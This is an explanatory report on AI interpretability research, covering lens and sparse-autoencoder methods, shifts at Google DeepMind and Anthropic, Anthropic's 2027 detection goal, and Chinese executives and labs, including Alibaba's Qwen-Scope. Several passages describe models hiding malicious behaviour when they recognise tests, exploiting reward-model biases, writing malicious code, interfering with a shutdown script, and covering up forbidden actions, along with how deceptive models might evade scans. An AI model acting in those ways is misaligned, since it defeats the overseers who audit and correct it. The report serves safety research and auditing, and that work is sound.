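- In alignment tests, words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared in the lens even when the model's text did not express them.
- Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared when the model recognised a test, and removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that it had concealed. This supports the Sonnet 4.5 experiment with a different technique.
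- The lens found traces of intent in two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in one that exploited biases in the system scoring its answers, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason for hope. If complex reasoning has to pass through the workspace, it will be hard for a model to plan an elaborate deception without leaving traces there. Korbak and colleagues made a similar argument about written reasoning. Neither argument covers harmful habits, which may not need elaborate reasoning, and most of what a model represents lies outside the workspace. A model that has learned to insert a particular weakness into code might do so as automatically as it uses correct grammar.

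The lens also works only for concepts that correspond to a single token, apart from some experimental extensions, and its output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to positions in the text that distort the average. They grouped similar activations, calculated a separate average for each group and learned to discard the bad groups. This made the lens more reliable on their tests, though they asked readers to treat the result as preliminary.

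The researchers then used the finding to train a model to state ethical principles if somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. When the researchers removed those representations, most of the improvement disappeared, which is strong evidence that the workspace affects behaviour. The result also complicates the use of the lens as an independent test. The researchers did not train the model on the lens's output, but the training fills the workspace with reassuring words. An auditor who later finds "honest" there will have to ask whether it reflects the model's plans or only its training.

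### Weak results for sparse autoencoders

Much of the optimism in 2024 rested on sparse autoencoders, and by 2025 researchers had started comparing them with methods that need less compute. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports one comparison on 113 tasks. For each task, the researchers trained ordinary probes and probes that could use only 16 or 128 autoencoder features, then picked the most promising one. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, they picked an autoencoder probe on only 14 tasks, or 12%. Adding autoencoder probes to the choices made overall performance slightly worse, presumably because some that looked best when the researchers chose them did less well on new data.

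The researchers acknowledge that large, balanced sets of examples favour ordinary probes. But the result still matters for detecting known problems, such as lying. If there are good examples of honest and dishonest answers, a simple probe on the same activations may detect lying better than an autoencoder. Autoencoders are more useful when researchers do not know what to look for. Reliably detecting most problems would require both monitoring for known problems and discovering unknown ones.

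*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that both simple probes and sparse autoencoders fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. This happens because of superposition. When a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, a dividing line that separates two concepts in the training examples can fail on other combinations, which would not happen if the model had no more concepts than dimensions. In a toy example with three concepts, an autoencoder failed on a pair it had not seen together, even with the correct answers available in training. Sparse coding, a slower method that searches for the best explanation of each set of activations separately, recovered all three concepts.

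A safety scan needs this ability because researchers may train a deception probe on models that lie about arithmetic and then need it to work on a model that conceals a security breach. The toy example suggests that the activations still contain the information and that better methods could extract it, but it cannot show that those methods will work on a commercial model.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 overview for general readers, describes the disappointment more broadly. Different teams mapped the same model and got different features. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text or to text with no obvious connection. Attempts to use the maps for practical work such as lie detection "generally failed to outperform simpler methods". The overview adds that the field has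 started to feel exciting again as researchers try a wider range of techniques.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

Nanda had been one of the field's best-known optimists. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), a personal essay published in May, he argued that current research would not produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise". He wanted the research to continue as one of several defences.

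His main reason is that it is hard to prove that something is absent. As Nanda points out, researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis, but if they see no circuit for deception, they may have missed it. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 10% chance of being deceptive, and that a scan catches 80% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If the scan finds nothing, the chance that the model is deceptive falls to about 2.3%, which is a valuable result. But if the model is good at hiding and the scan would catch it only 20% of the time, a clean scan reduces the chance only to about 8.6%.

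The same reasoning shows why an imperfect scan can still help. If the scan misses 20% of dangerous faults and behavioural tests miss 30%, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 6%. If the same clever model defeats both, the combined figure could be as high as 20%. An additional check is most useful when it fails for different reasons, and interpretability is a good candidate because it does not rely on the model's words being true. Nanda also thinks it unfair to dismiss behavioural tests as unreliable without demanding the same rigour of interpretability.

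Amodei would not necessarily disagree. He never claims in his essay that interpretability is the only route to safety, and he wanted developers to use scans alongside training and alignment methods. Nanda doubted that any method would be highly reliable for systems much more intelligent than people, while the 2027 goal was to reliably detect most problems in models of roughly that date. Anthropic could still meet its goal even if Nanda is right about superintelligence. Nanda's argument bears more directly on Amodei's longer-term bet about "even very advanced AI".

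In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Nanda described an experiment in which a model interfered with a script that would shut it down. Some people had taken this as a sign of self-preservation. Nanda's team started with the simplest method, reading the model's written reasoning, and found that the model was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the task, it stopped resisting. The team needed no interpretability tools, which Nanda called slightly embarrassing.

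The other example shows how a convincing experiment inside a model can mislead. Researchers altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave directions by train to Rome. They seemed to have edited a fact, but later work suggested that they might have added a new signal strong enough to drown out the old one. If a user mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the altered model also answered "Rome". Someone who tried to remove dangerous knowledge this way might only hide it. The same caution applies to the swap of Texas for California, although that experiment tested a narrower claim about which step the model uses.

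Wiblin sums up Nanda's change of view as a move from a low chance of an "incredibly big deal" to a high chance of a "medium big deal". Sparse autoencoders, the field's biggest bet, had fallen short of expectations, and simple probes had often worked better. In December 2025 Nanda said in his talk that his team had given up on completely reverse-engineering models and would instead work on problems that matter for safety. The team would measure its progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real problem. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's statement of the new approach, advises researchers to try the simplest methods first and to invent new ones only when those fail.

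Some researchers think this approach will produce the wrong kind of progress. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of the team's statement, argues that interpretability takes a lot of resources and has to compete on each task with less demanding methods that never look inside the model. Work then survives because it scored well, whether or not it explained anything. Its example is the tool that describes activations in sentences. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the tool may invent the thought it describes.

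The pragmatic standard is fairer for the 2027 goal, because the goal is to detect problems. The critique has more force for problems nobody has seen before. Proxy tasks test for faults that researchers already know about, so a method that beats its rivals on them may still miss a new kind of fault, where understanding how the model works internally could help.

Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that the team had historically aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks, but over the past year had turned towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Both Lindsey and Nanda had signed Sharkey and colleagues' list of open problems, so the two teams had been in contact about the field's weaknesses for some time. Lindsey does not present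 the change as a response to Nanda.

Nanda prefers simple methods, and one of them, reading a model's reasoning, worked very well in 2025. But Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. As written reasoning becomes less informative, developers will need to look inside models more, even if the tools for doing so have improved less than they hoped. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. His team now spends much of its effort explaining such behaviour after it happens.

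### Ten faults, one of them dangerous

Suppose that a new model has ten faults, and that a scan has a probability of 0.8 of catching each of them, independently of the others. If "most" means at least six, the probability that the scan catches most of them is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{10-k} \approx 0.967$$

The scan therefore catches most of the faults 96.7% of the time, but it catches all ten only about 10.7% of the time (0.8<sup>10</sup>). On this reading, a company could meet its goal almost every time and still release a model with an undetected fault about nine times out of ten.

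Suppose nine of the faults are harmless quirks and the tenth is a tendency to deceive the developers. The scan misses the dangerous fault 20% of the time. In 18.3% of all cases, it misses the dangerous fault but catches at least six of the other nine. The developers would then see a long list of problems and might well conclude that the audit was thorough.

The doubtful assumption is that the scan detects each fault independently. Faults that come from the same flaw in training may all be easy or all be hard to detect. More seriously, a deceptive model has a reason to hide its deception but not a habit of overusing commas. If the scan catches the deceptive tendency only 20% of the time and each of the other nine faults 80% of the time, it still catches at least six faults in 92.8% of cases, so the overall score hardly changes even though the scan usually misses the dangerous fault.

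### What would count as success

A fair test would use a set of models, some with planted faults of several kinds and some without, and the auditors should not know which are which. Anthropic would report how many faults the auditors found and how many false alarms they raised, with separate results for deception, power-seeking and other dangerous faults. A second group would audit the same models without interpretability tools, because good results might otherwise be due to skilled questioning rather than the tools.

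The number of faults matters too. If auditors found eight out of ten, the true detection rate could plausibly range from about 49% to 94%, so the result would not quite establish that they catch most faults. With 24 out of 30, the range would be about 63% to 90%. To check that the scan also catches natural faults, Anthropic could record its findings before each release and compare them with the problems that users and outside evaluators find over the following months.

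Anthropic already sets some of its goals in roughly this way. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026 it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic said in advance how it would make the comparison and that it had only moderate confidence of success. It reported meeting the goal on 6 October. The interpretability goal, as Amodei announced it, had no comparable test.

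### The news in late 2026

By early December 2026 Anthropic does not appear to have announced that it had met, postponed or abandoned the interpretability goal. Amodei published his second essay on pacing on 30 November, with news about safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It also began assessing how major new algorithms affect its ability to monitor models before it uses those algorithms in training. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, so it did not result from a scan finding a fault in a model.

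Lindsey's update is the closest thing to an assessment of the goal. He does not cite meeting a 2027 target as a reason for the new priorities, and fully understanding models is no longer the main focus. The change could still help Anthropic detect most problems, since a team that concentrates on monitoring and audits is more likely to produce a usable detector than one that is mapping every circuit. But research that produces results 6 to 18 months after the update will do so between June 2027 and June 2028. That is too late if "by 2027" means the start of the year, and only partly in time if it means the end.

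## What do the heads of Chinese AI companies say about it?

At least one head of a Chinese AI company, Tencent founder and chief executive Pony Ma, has publicly called for AI that people can understand. He did so in 2018, almost seven years before Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*, though he meant something broader than Amodei did. Since 2023, prominent interviews with other Chinese company heads have focused on human-level AI, technical bottlenecks, business uses and security. These interviews are fairly good evidence that interpretability is not one of their main themes, but only weak evidence that they almost never mention it.

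### Promoting it and mentioning it

The claim that the heads of Chinese AI companies almost never mention interpretability could mean that they do not promote it, or that it hardly ever comes up when they speak. Readers can check the first meaning using headlines, summaries and interview introductions, where journalists usually put the main themes. Checking the second requires complete transcripts, because a remark may take up one sentence of a two-hour conversation.

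The test by headlines is seriously flawed because Hassabis would fail it too, although he has discussed the subject twice. It can show that no Chinese executive resembles Amodei, but most American executives don't resemble him either.

A full search has to be in Chinese. Besides 可解释性, the useful terms are 机制可解释性 (mechanistic interpretability) and 黑箱 or 黑盒 (both "black box"). Somebody then has to read each result in context, because 可解释性 can mean either interpretability or explainability. Even a careful search would miss some relevant remarks, including Ma's.

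### Pony Ma's four questions

On 17 September 2018, Pony Ma of Tencent gave a keynote speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. *Business leaders have their say on AI* (Jie Zhang, 2018) reports that he put four questions to the industry, including whether AI would be "known, controlled, available and reliable". He raised these questions himself, unlike Altman in Geneva, but he was asking about AI in general. *Tencent's Pony Ma Calls For New AI Safeguards at Global Industry Forum* (Xu, 2018) leads instead with his call to change traditional security methods.

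Tencent later presented the questions as requirements. Tencent Research Institute, the company's policy research group, says Ma proposed that AI "needs to be available, reliable, comprehensible, and controllable". Its dean, Jason Si, abbreviated the English words to ARCC, pronounced "ark", and compared the principles to Noah's Ark.

The Chinese word translated as "known" and "comprehensible" is 可知 (kězhī), which means "knowable". It is vaguer than 可解释性 (interpretability), because people can know what an AI product does and who is responsible for it without knowing how the model works. Ma used this word, so a search for the usual technical terms would miss his remark.

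*These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI* (2019), a World Economic Forum article about Ma's framework, gives the fullest explanation of the principle. It says the hidden layers of a deep neural network make it impenetrable "even for its developers", which is close to Amodei's later complaint. It also warns that if an algorithm is involved in a car accident, finding the cause might take years. Engineers would probably have to examine how the system reached its decision, so this example comes close to interpretability as a safety tool.

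The article recommends "algorithmic transparency", simple explanations for users and public participation in AI development. It also says companies should have to tell customers about a system's purpose, performance, limits and effects. A company could do all of this without reverse-engineering any part of a model. The article mentions research on explainable models only briefly. The explanation of the principle is the article's, not Ma's, so it does not show that Ma was thinking about neural networks.

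Tencent's Miying system was already helping radiologists in hundreds of hospitals look for signs of cancer, and had flagged hundreds of thousands of high-risk cases. A radiologist would want to know why the system had picked out a particular image. But the article uses Miying to show that AI should be widely available, and does not mention it under comprehensibility.

Ma is therefore an exception to the claim, though mostly in the sense of explainability. He is a weak counterexample if the claim is about today's language models, because he spoke more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. At the same conference a year later, he called for global governance of AI and for countries to overcome trade disputes and technological competition (Qiu, 2019, *AI Needs Global Control, Geopolitical Spats Must Be Overcome*). One speech on a different subject does not show that he had lost interest in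 the earlier one.

### What the others talk about

The table lists statements by Ma and five other company heads. The last column shows whether interpretability was a leading subject, not whether the speaker ever used the word.

| Person and company | Date | Occasion | Leading subject | Was interpretability a leading subject? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Ma, Tencent | 17 September 2018 | Speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference | New security methods; whether AI will be known, controlled, available and reliable | Partly: "knowable" AI, closer to explainability |
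| Pony Ma, Tencent | 29 August 2019 | Speech at the same conference | Global governance and cooperation | No |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | May 2023 | Interview with the Chinese outlet Waves | Building human-level AI | No |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | 2024 | Second interview with Waves | Basic technology and open models | No |
| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | After October 2023 | Two-hour interview | Models that can take in very long texts | No |
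| Zhang Peng, Zhipu | 30 September 2025 | Remarks reported by Reuters | Whether superintelligence will arrive by 2030 | No |
| Zhang Peng, Zhipu | Undated | Interview with the founder of Xueqiu | Bottlenecks in AI, uses and business model | No |
| Zhou Hongyi, 360 | March 2024 | Interviews during China's annual political meetings | Regulation of AI security | No |
| Zhou Hongyi, 360 | 31 July 2024 | Interview in Beijing | Attacks that use AI, and weaknesses in models | No |
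| Zhou Hongyi, 360 | November 2024 | Interview at the World Internet Conference | Specialised models for industry | No |
| Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | 4 February 2026 | Live dialogue on a state media platform | AI agents for businesses | No |

Liang is the hardest of these men to judge because he says so little in public. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters report from January 2025, says he had given two interviews to Waves and otherwise stayed mostly out of view. The first, Yu Lili's *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), describes his new company's aims as building human-level AI and researching the mysteries of artificial general intelligence. That could include finding out how models work, but the emphasis is on making them. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of the second, introduces the company by describing its focus on basic technology,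 its commitment to release its models openly and the price war it started.

Outside researchers can study a model's internals only if they have its weights, so an executive who releases them may do more for interpretability than one who praises the field. But Liang's commitment to openness is not evidence that he had interpretability research in mind.

Moonshot's Yang Zhilin has a different technical preoccupation, long context. The interviewers in *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin* say the point they remembered best was "Lossless long context is everything". Context is the text a model can take into account at once, and Moonshot's first chatbot, Kimi, accepted 200,000 characters. Yang expected long context to make chatbots more personal, because a model that could read a user's whole history would not need further training to suit that user.

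Interviewers also influence which topics come up. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, the founder of Xueqiu, a Chinese investment platform, asked Zhang Peng whether computing power, data or algorithms were the biggest bottleneck for AI. Zhang said the answer changes over time. Many people first thought better algorithms were the key, and later worried about running out of data. Understanding the models was not among the options, and an investor interested in Zhipu's growth had little reason to add it.

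Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who runs 01.AI, called 2026 the "Year Zero" for companies to start using groups of AI agents when discussing their business value, according to *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE* (2026). This was five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Lee may well have discussed the dangers of such systems elsewhere, but the summary of this conversation is mostly about their benefits and the skills young people will need.

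### When they talk about risk

Of these men, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese internet security company 360, talks about risk most often. In March 2024, he was a member of China's national political advisory body. *《中国日报》等刊发全国政协委员周鸿祎两会采访*, 360's collection of his press interviews from that month, quotes his view that problems with AI's technology, content and ethics pose significant dangers. He planned to propose that the state regulate AI security, and gave realistic fake videos used for fraud as an example.

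China Daily (2024) reported that in July 2024 Zhou distinguished the security risks of language models themselves from their misuse by criminals to write attack software and build phishing websites. Developers could use interpretability to address the first, for instance to find out why a model obeys a malicious instruction. Zhou proposed using AI against AI-enhanced attacks, because older security methods could not cope with them.

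Zhou Hongyi made a similar proposal after DeepSeek became popular. He told CGTN, China's international state broadcaster, that people should pay attention to AI security and that his side had suggested the country use "a related security model", according to CEOInterviews' *Zhou Hongyi on AI safety*. A separate model that guards another resembles the classifiers that Anthropic uses. Both control a model's inputs or outputs without requiring anyone to understand what happens inside it. Zhou also has a commercial reason to recommend security products.

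The English translations may make Zhou's concerns sound narrower than they are. Chinese has one word, 安全 (ānquán), for both "safety" and "security", so a translator has to decide whether he means accidents or attacks. His examples are mostly attacks, fraud and harmful content, so "security" is a reasonable choice.

By November 2024, Zhou also had an international platform for these concerns. According to a newspaper interview by Ren and Yang (2024), *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路*, he had been elected a chairman of the World Internet Conference's first committee on AI, the only entrepreneur among its chairmen. The committee was to work on AI standards and international governance. In the interview, however, he argued mainly for specialised models, saying that China still faced limits on chips and data and should play to its strengths.

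Asked about superintelligence in September 2025, Zhang Peng said that AI might surpass people by 2030, but probably only in some respects, and that the concept was too vague to tie to a specific time (Reuters, *Partial superintelligence by 2030?*, 2025). Someone with this view could still think interpretability matters, but Zhang's remarks, unlike Amodei's forecast, give no deadline for achieving it.

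The most notable statement about safety at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference came from President Xi Jinping. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion by specialists on Chinese technology policy, reports that he referred to "loss of control", his first known mention of that risk specifically in connection with AI. The specialists were unsure whether he meant that models might pursue goals their developers had not intended. A Chinese company head could therefore raise loss of control in public without departing from the official line, but the speech is not evidence that any of them did.

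### Replies to Amodei's September essay

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* gave Chinese company heads an occasion to discuss safety, including interpretability. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that Chinese developers, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi, released 16 models in a month even as he urged restraint. The article quotes no company head in reply, but it reports a DeepSeek engineer's objections.

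Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) identifies the engineer as Liu Shengyu, whose personal blog post spread widely. Liu did not deny that AI was dangerous. He expected it to match or surpass his own skill at writing kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations on chips, within six months to a year. He worried that a few companies would control the best systems while everybody else made do with weak ones, and he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make advanced AI open and cheap.

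Interpretability does little to settle who owns a model, so Liu's complaint would still apply even if Anthropic understood Claude completely. By 18 September DeepSeek had neither commented in his support nor asked him to take the post down, so it is unclear whether Liang agrees with him.

The official replies also focused on motives. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reports that an editorial in the state-owned *China Daily* called the American proposals a coordinated attempt to preserve American dominance. A Foreign Ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering". Yet on the day of the editorial, China published an updated safety framework that warned about AI systems improving themselves, a danger Amodei had also raised.

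The discussion continued in December at a forum in Hong Kong, after Amodei and Altman had both published new essays. Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* names participants from a state laboratory, a university and a research institute, none of whom runs an AI company. One, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, came close to the argument for interpretability when he warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits set for it.

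These replies are weak evidence of what the critics think about interpretability. Amodei's essay was mainly about speed and China, so critics could answer every point they cared about without mentioning interpretability. Altman and Musk publicly backed the essay, but their support is equally weak evidence of their views on interpretability.

### What Chinese companies have signed

In May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The commitments do not require interpretability research. The signatories promised to assess severe risks, publish a framework for managing them and set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised to be open with the public about how they did this, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

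Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the same text, so the omission is not evidence of a difference between Chinese and American companies. It mostly reflects what the governments and companies could agree on in 2024.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. The commitments cover safety teams, testing that tries to make models misbehave, data security and research on the safety of advanced systems. The companies also promised transparency, meaning disclosure of information such as a model's capabilities and limitations.

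Transparency in this sense differs from interpretability, because a company can publish every test result for a model whose workings it does not understand. Neither pledge goes as far as the disclosure rules that Amodei requested in 2025, which covered companies' use of interpretability. The pledges show that the companies are willing to make public promises about safety, but they do not show what the heads of those companies think about interpretability.

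### How much silence would prove

Liang had given the press only two interviews by January 2025. Even if interpretability came up in neither, that would not show that he cares less about it than Hassabis does. The subject came up in two of Hassabis's four public conversations between 2024 and 2026. If a Chinese executive raised it at the same rate, and each interview were independent of the others, there would still be a one in four chance that it came up in neither of two interviews.

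The number of interviews needed depends on how strong the claim is. Suppose "almost never" means in fewer than one long interview in ten. If the true rate were exactly one in ten, the probability of finding no mention in *n* interviews would be

$$0.9^n$$

which falls below 5% only when *n* reaches 29. Five complete interviews without a mention would be enough, on the same standard, to reject the idea that a person raises the subject as often as Hassabis did, since 0.5<sup>5</sup> is about 3%. It is therefore much easier to show that a particular Chinese executive talks about interpretability less than Hassabis than to show that he almost never does.

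Both calculations are reliable only if the interviews are a fair sample, and they probably aren't. Several Chinese company heads seldom speak in public. Many of their interviews exist only as video, and automatic transcripts can get technical terms wrong. Translators choose which interviews to publish in English, and foreign readers may be more interested in competition with America than in research methods. If a search finds nothing, the executive may not have mentioned the subject, or the search may have missed the right recording.

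The ten people whose statements matter most also include Yan Junjie of MiniMax, Eddie Wu of Alibaba, Robin Li of Baidu and Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan. Liang's and Zhou's statements are not evidence about these four. Li and Wu run much larger companies than most of the others and speak to customers who may want reasons for a model's output, so a search of their speeches might well find 可解释性 used to mean giving such reasons.

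Liang, Yang, Zhang Peng, Zhou and Lee do not make interpretability a leading subject in these statements, and none of the reports of Chinese replies to Amodei's September essay quotes a company head on the subject. In 2018 Ma asked for knowable AI, mostly in a sense closer to explainability. This sample does not show whether Chinese company heads mention interpretability less often than Hassabis or Altman, or almost never.

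## Who does interpretability research in China?

Chinese researchers publish interpretability work whether or not company heads talk about it. Most of it seems to come from universities and state-backed laboratories, as does Chinese research on AI safety in general. But at least one of the largest companies, Alibaba, has also published a long interpretability study of its own models and released the tools.

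### Fudan's open dictionaries

Qiu Xipeng's team at Fudan University in Shanghai releases its software under the name OpenMOSS. In October 2024, the team's *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) presented 256 sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from the American company Meta. The team trained four kinds of autoencoder on each of the model's 32 layers, in two sizes with about 32,000 and 128,000 features (32 × 4 × 2 = 256). It published the set so that other laboratories that need autoencoders to study the model would not have to repeat the training.

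Having two sizes let the team study what a larger dictionary adds. A feature for Texas in the small dictionary might split in the large one into features for Texan cities and Texan politics. He and colleagues found that splitting leads to new features as well as finer labels for existing ones.

Some of the same researchers have also used learned features more ambitiously, to find circuits in Othello-GPT, a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey of the field, cites the study, by He, Qiu and four colleagues. They wanted to find circuits without patching, which means replacing activations in one run of the model with activations from another, as Anthropic's researchers did when they swapped Texas for California.

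Researchers now use Llama Scope as one of the sets they compare new autoencoders with. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares its own autoencoders with those in Llama Scope, Google's Gemma Scope and Alibaba's Qwen-Scope.

### Other universities and the Shanghai laboratory

At Zhejiang University, Zhang Ningyu and Chen Huajun's group studies how language models store knowledge and how researchers can change it, the same problem behind the Eiffel Tower experiment. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a survey by Beijing-based Concordia AI, describes two other university projects. Researchers at Peking University used the equivalent of a simple probe to read what they called "belief statuses" from a model's activations, and took this as a sign that models have some ability to reason about what others believe. At the University of Hong Kong,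 Ma Yi led work on a language-model design meant to be mathematically interpretable from the start, without needing to be reverse-engineered.

Tsinghua University in Beijing had two of the 11 groups that Concordia considered central to Chinese safety research in 2024. Its College of AI launched a safety hub in July 2026, according to the notes to *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in which the host, Nathan Labenz, reports on a two-week trip. Speakers at the launch named research centres in Berkeley and London as their models. Labenz, whose podcast Anthropic sponsors, also says that Chinese interpretability research is growing and cites two papers from March 2026. *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* is motivated by the worry that a model may comply on the surface while its internal representations remain unaligned, the same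 worry that led Amodei to want a test independent of training. *SafeSeek* looks for general ways to find the circuits behind a model's safe behaviour.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the largest contributor to Chinese safety research. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* reports that it accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia's database and has a programme on safe and trustworthy AI. The government-backed laboratory also builds language models, so its safety researchers compete for resources with colleagues who make models more capable.

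China has almost no independent non-profit organisations that pay people to work on AI safety. ChinaTalk attributes this to a lack of funding. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, against $557 billion in the United States, and since 2016 a law has made it difficult for foreign organisations to fund Chinese ones. A graduate who wants to study how language models work internally therefore needs a place at a university, a state laboratory or a company.

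### Alibaba looks inside Qwen

Qwen is Alibaba's family of language models, many of which anyone can download. In May 2026 the Qwen team published *Qwen-Scope*, with sparse autoencoders for seven versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. The team writes that the "internal decision-making processes" of language models "remain largely opaque". Amodei has made the same complaint, but his main worry was that an opaque model might deceive people, while the Qwen team wants a practical tool for "controlling, auditing, and improving" models.

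The team trained a separate autoencoder for every layer of each model. The largest have about 128,000 features, while Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had more than 250 times as many. Almost none of the Qwen features are permanently inactive, whereas inactive features were a serious problem for Anthropic. But smaller autoencoders have less room for rare concepts, which may be the ones that matter in a safety audit.

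In one example of the tool's use, a Qwen model unexpectedly mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The researchers ranked the features by how active they were during that answer, found a strongly active one for Chinese text and suppressed it. The model then answered only in English. In another example, they amplified a feature for classical Chinese, and the model continued a modern story in a classical style. The researchers selected both examples, which do not show how often the method works.

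The team tested the features more systematically as detectors of toxic language. It gave the model toxic and clean texts and calculated, for each feature *f*, how much more often it became active on the toxic ones:

$$\Delta_f = P(f \text{ active} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(f \text{ active} \mid \text{clean})$$

The researchers kept the few features with the largest differences and flagged a new text as toxic if any of these features became active anywhere in it. On 1,000 English texts, half of them toxic, the best version scored above 0.90 on a measure that combines the share of toxic texts caught with the share of warnings that are correct. With a tenth of the 2,000 toxic examples per language, the method kept about 99% of its performance across 13 languages.

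That score would look worse in real use, where toxic texts are rare. If only 1% of messages were toxic, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones would raise 11 false alarms for every correct warning. Features the team found with English examples also worked well in Russian and French, but noticeably less well in Chinese, Arabic and Amharic. The method's clearest advantages are that it needs few labelled examples and lets a reviewer trace each warning to a particular feature and word. Where labelled examples are plentiful, an ordinary probe may do just as well, judging by the comparison on 113 tasks.

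### Safety training guided by features

The part of Alibaba's study most relevant to safety deals with the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers write or collect these examples by category and easily miss unusual cases. The Qwen team instead looked for safety-related features that the existing examples never activated. It had another model write requests to match each missing feature, along with a refusal or a helpful answer, and kept only the requests that activated the feature.

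The new examples covered 99.74% of the target features, far more than the same number of randomly written safety examples. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the team had thrown away every example that missed its target. A better test is how a model behaves after training on them. The team first measured Qwen3-8B after ordinary training, with these results:

| Training examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Overall accuracy |
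|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| General and 8,000 on safety | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| General and 120,000 on safety | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |
| General and 200,000 on safety | 24.0% | 19.0% | 78.50% |

Overall accuracy is the average of two success rates, for resisting harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. Going from 8,000 to 120,000 safety examples hardly made the model safer but greatly reduced its refusals of harmless requests. According to the team, 4,000 ordinary safety examples together with 4,000 guided by features nearly matched the result with 120,000. If other laboratories can repeat this, interpretability would greatly reduce the number of examples needed for safety training. The model would still be far from safe, since about a quarter of harmful requests succeeded even after training on 200,000 ordinary examples.

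The Qwen team also used features to correct models during training, which comes close to what Amodei warned against in his footnote about the test set. To stop models from switching languages, it penalized activity in the features for the unwanted language. As with a feature for lying, a model could learn to get around the penalty, but here developers would notice because Chinese characters would still appear in its answers. The team used a safer method to stop endless repetition. It turned up the features for repetition so that the model produced repetitive text, then used that text in training as examples of what to avoid.

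Another application saves money on testing. Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are sets of standard questions, and many of the questions test nearly the same thing. The team recorded which features each question activated and estimated how repetitive a benchmark was from how soon additional questions stopped activating new features. This estimate ranked 17 benchmarks in a similar order to a direct method that required testing 26 versions of a model (a rank correlation of about 0.85). The harder MATH set activated about 63% of the features activated by GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but GSM8K activated only 10% of the features activated by MATH. The team concluded that a developer who already uses MATH can drop GSM8K.

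Qwen-Scope has limits for anyone who wants to audit Alibaba's models independently:

- All but one of the seven models are base versions, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* therefore provides autoencoders for the Qwen3 assistants, which are closer to what people actually use.
- The Qwen team trained its autoencoders on private data, so outsiders cannot repeat the work exactly.
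- It left out extremely large activations, which often occur at the first word of a text and can distort training. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tested six of the Qwen autoencoders as well as sets from Google, Fudan and OpenAI, points out that the team does not say exactly where it drew the line.

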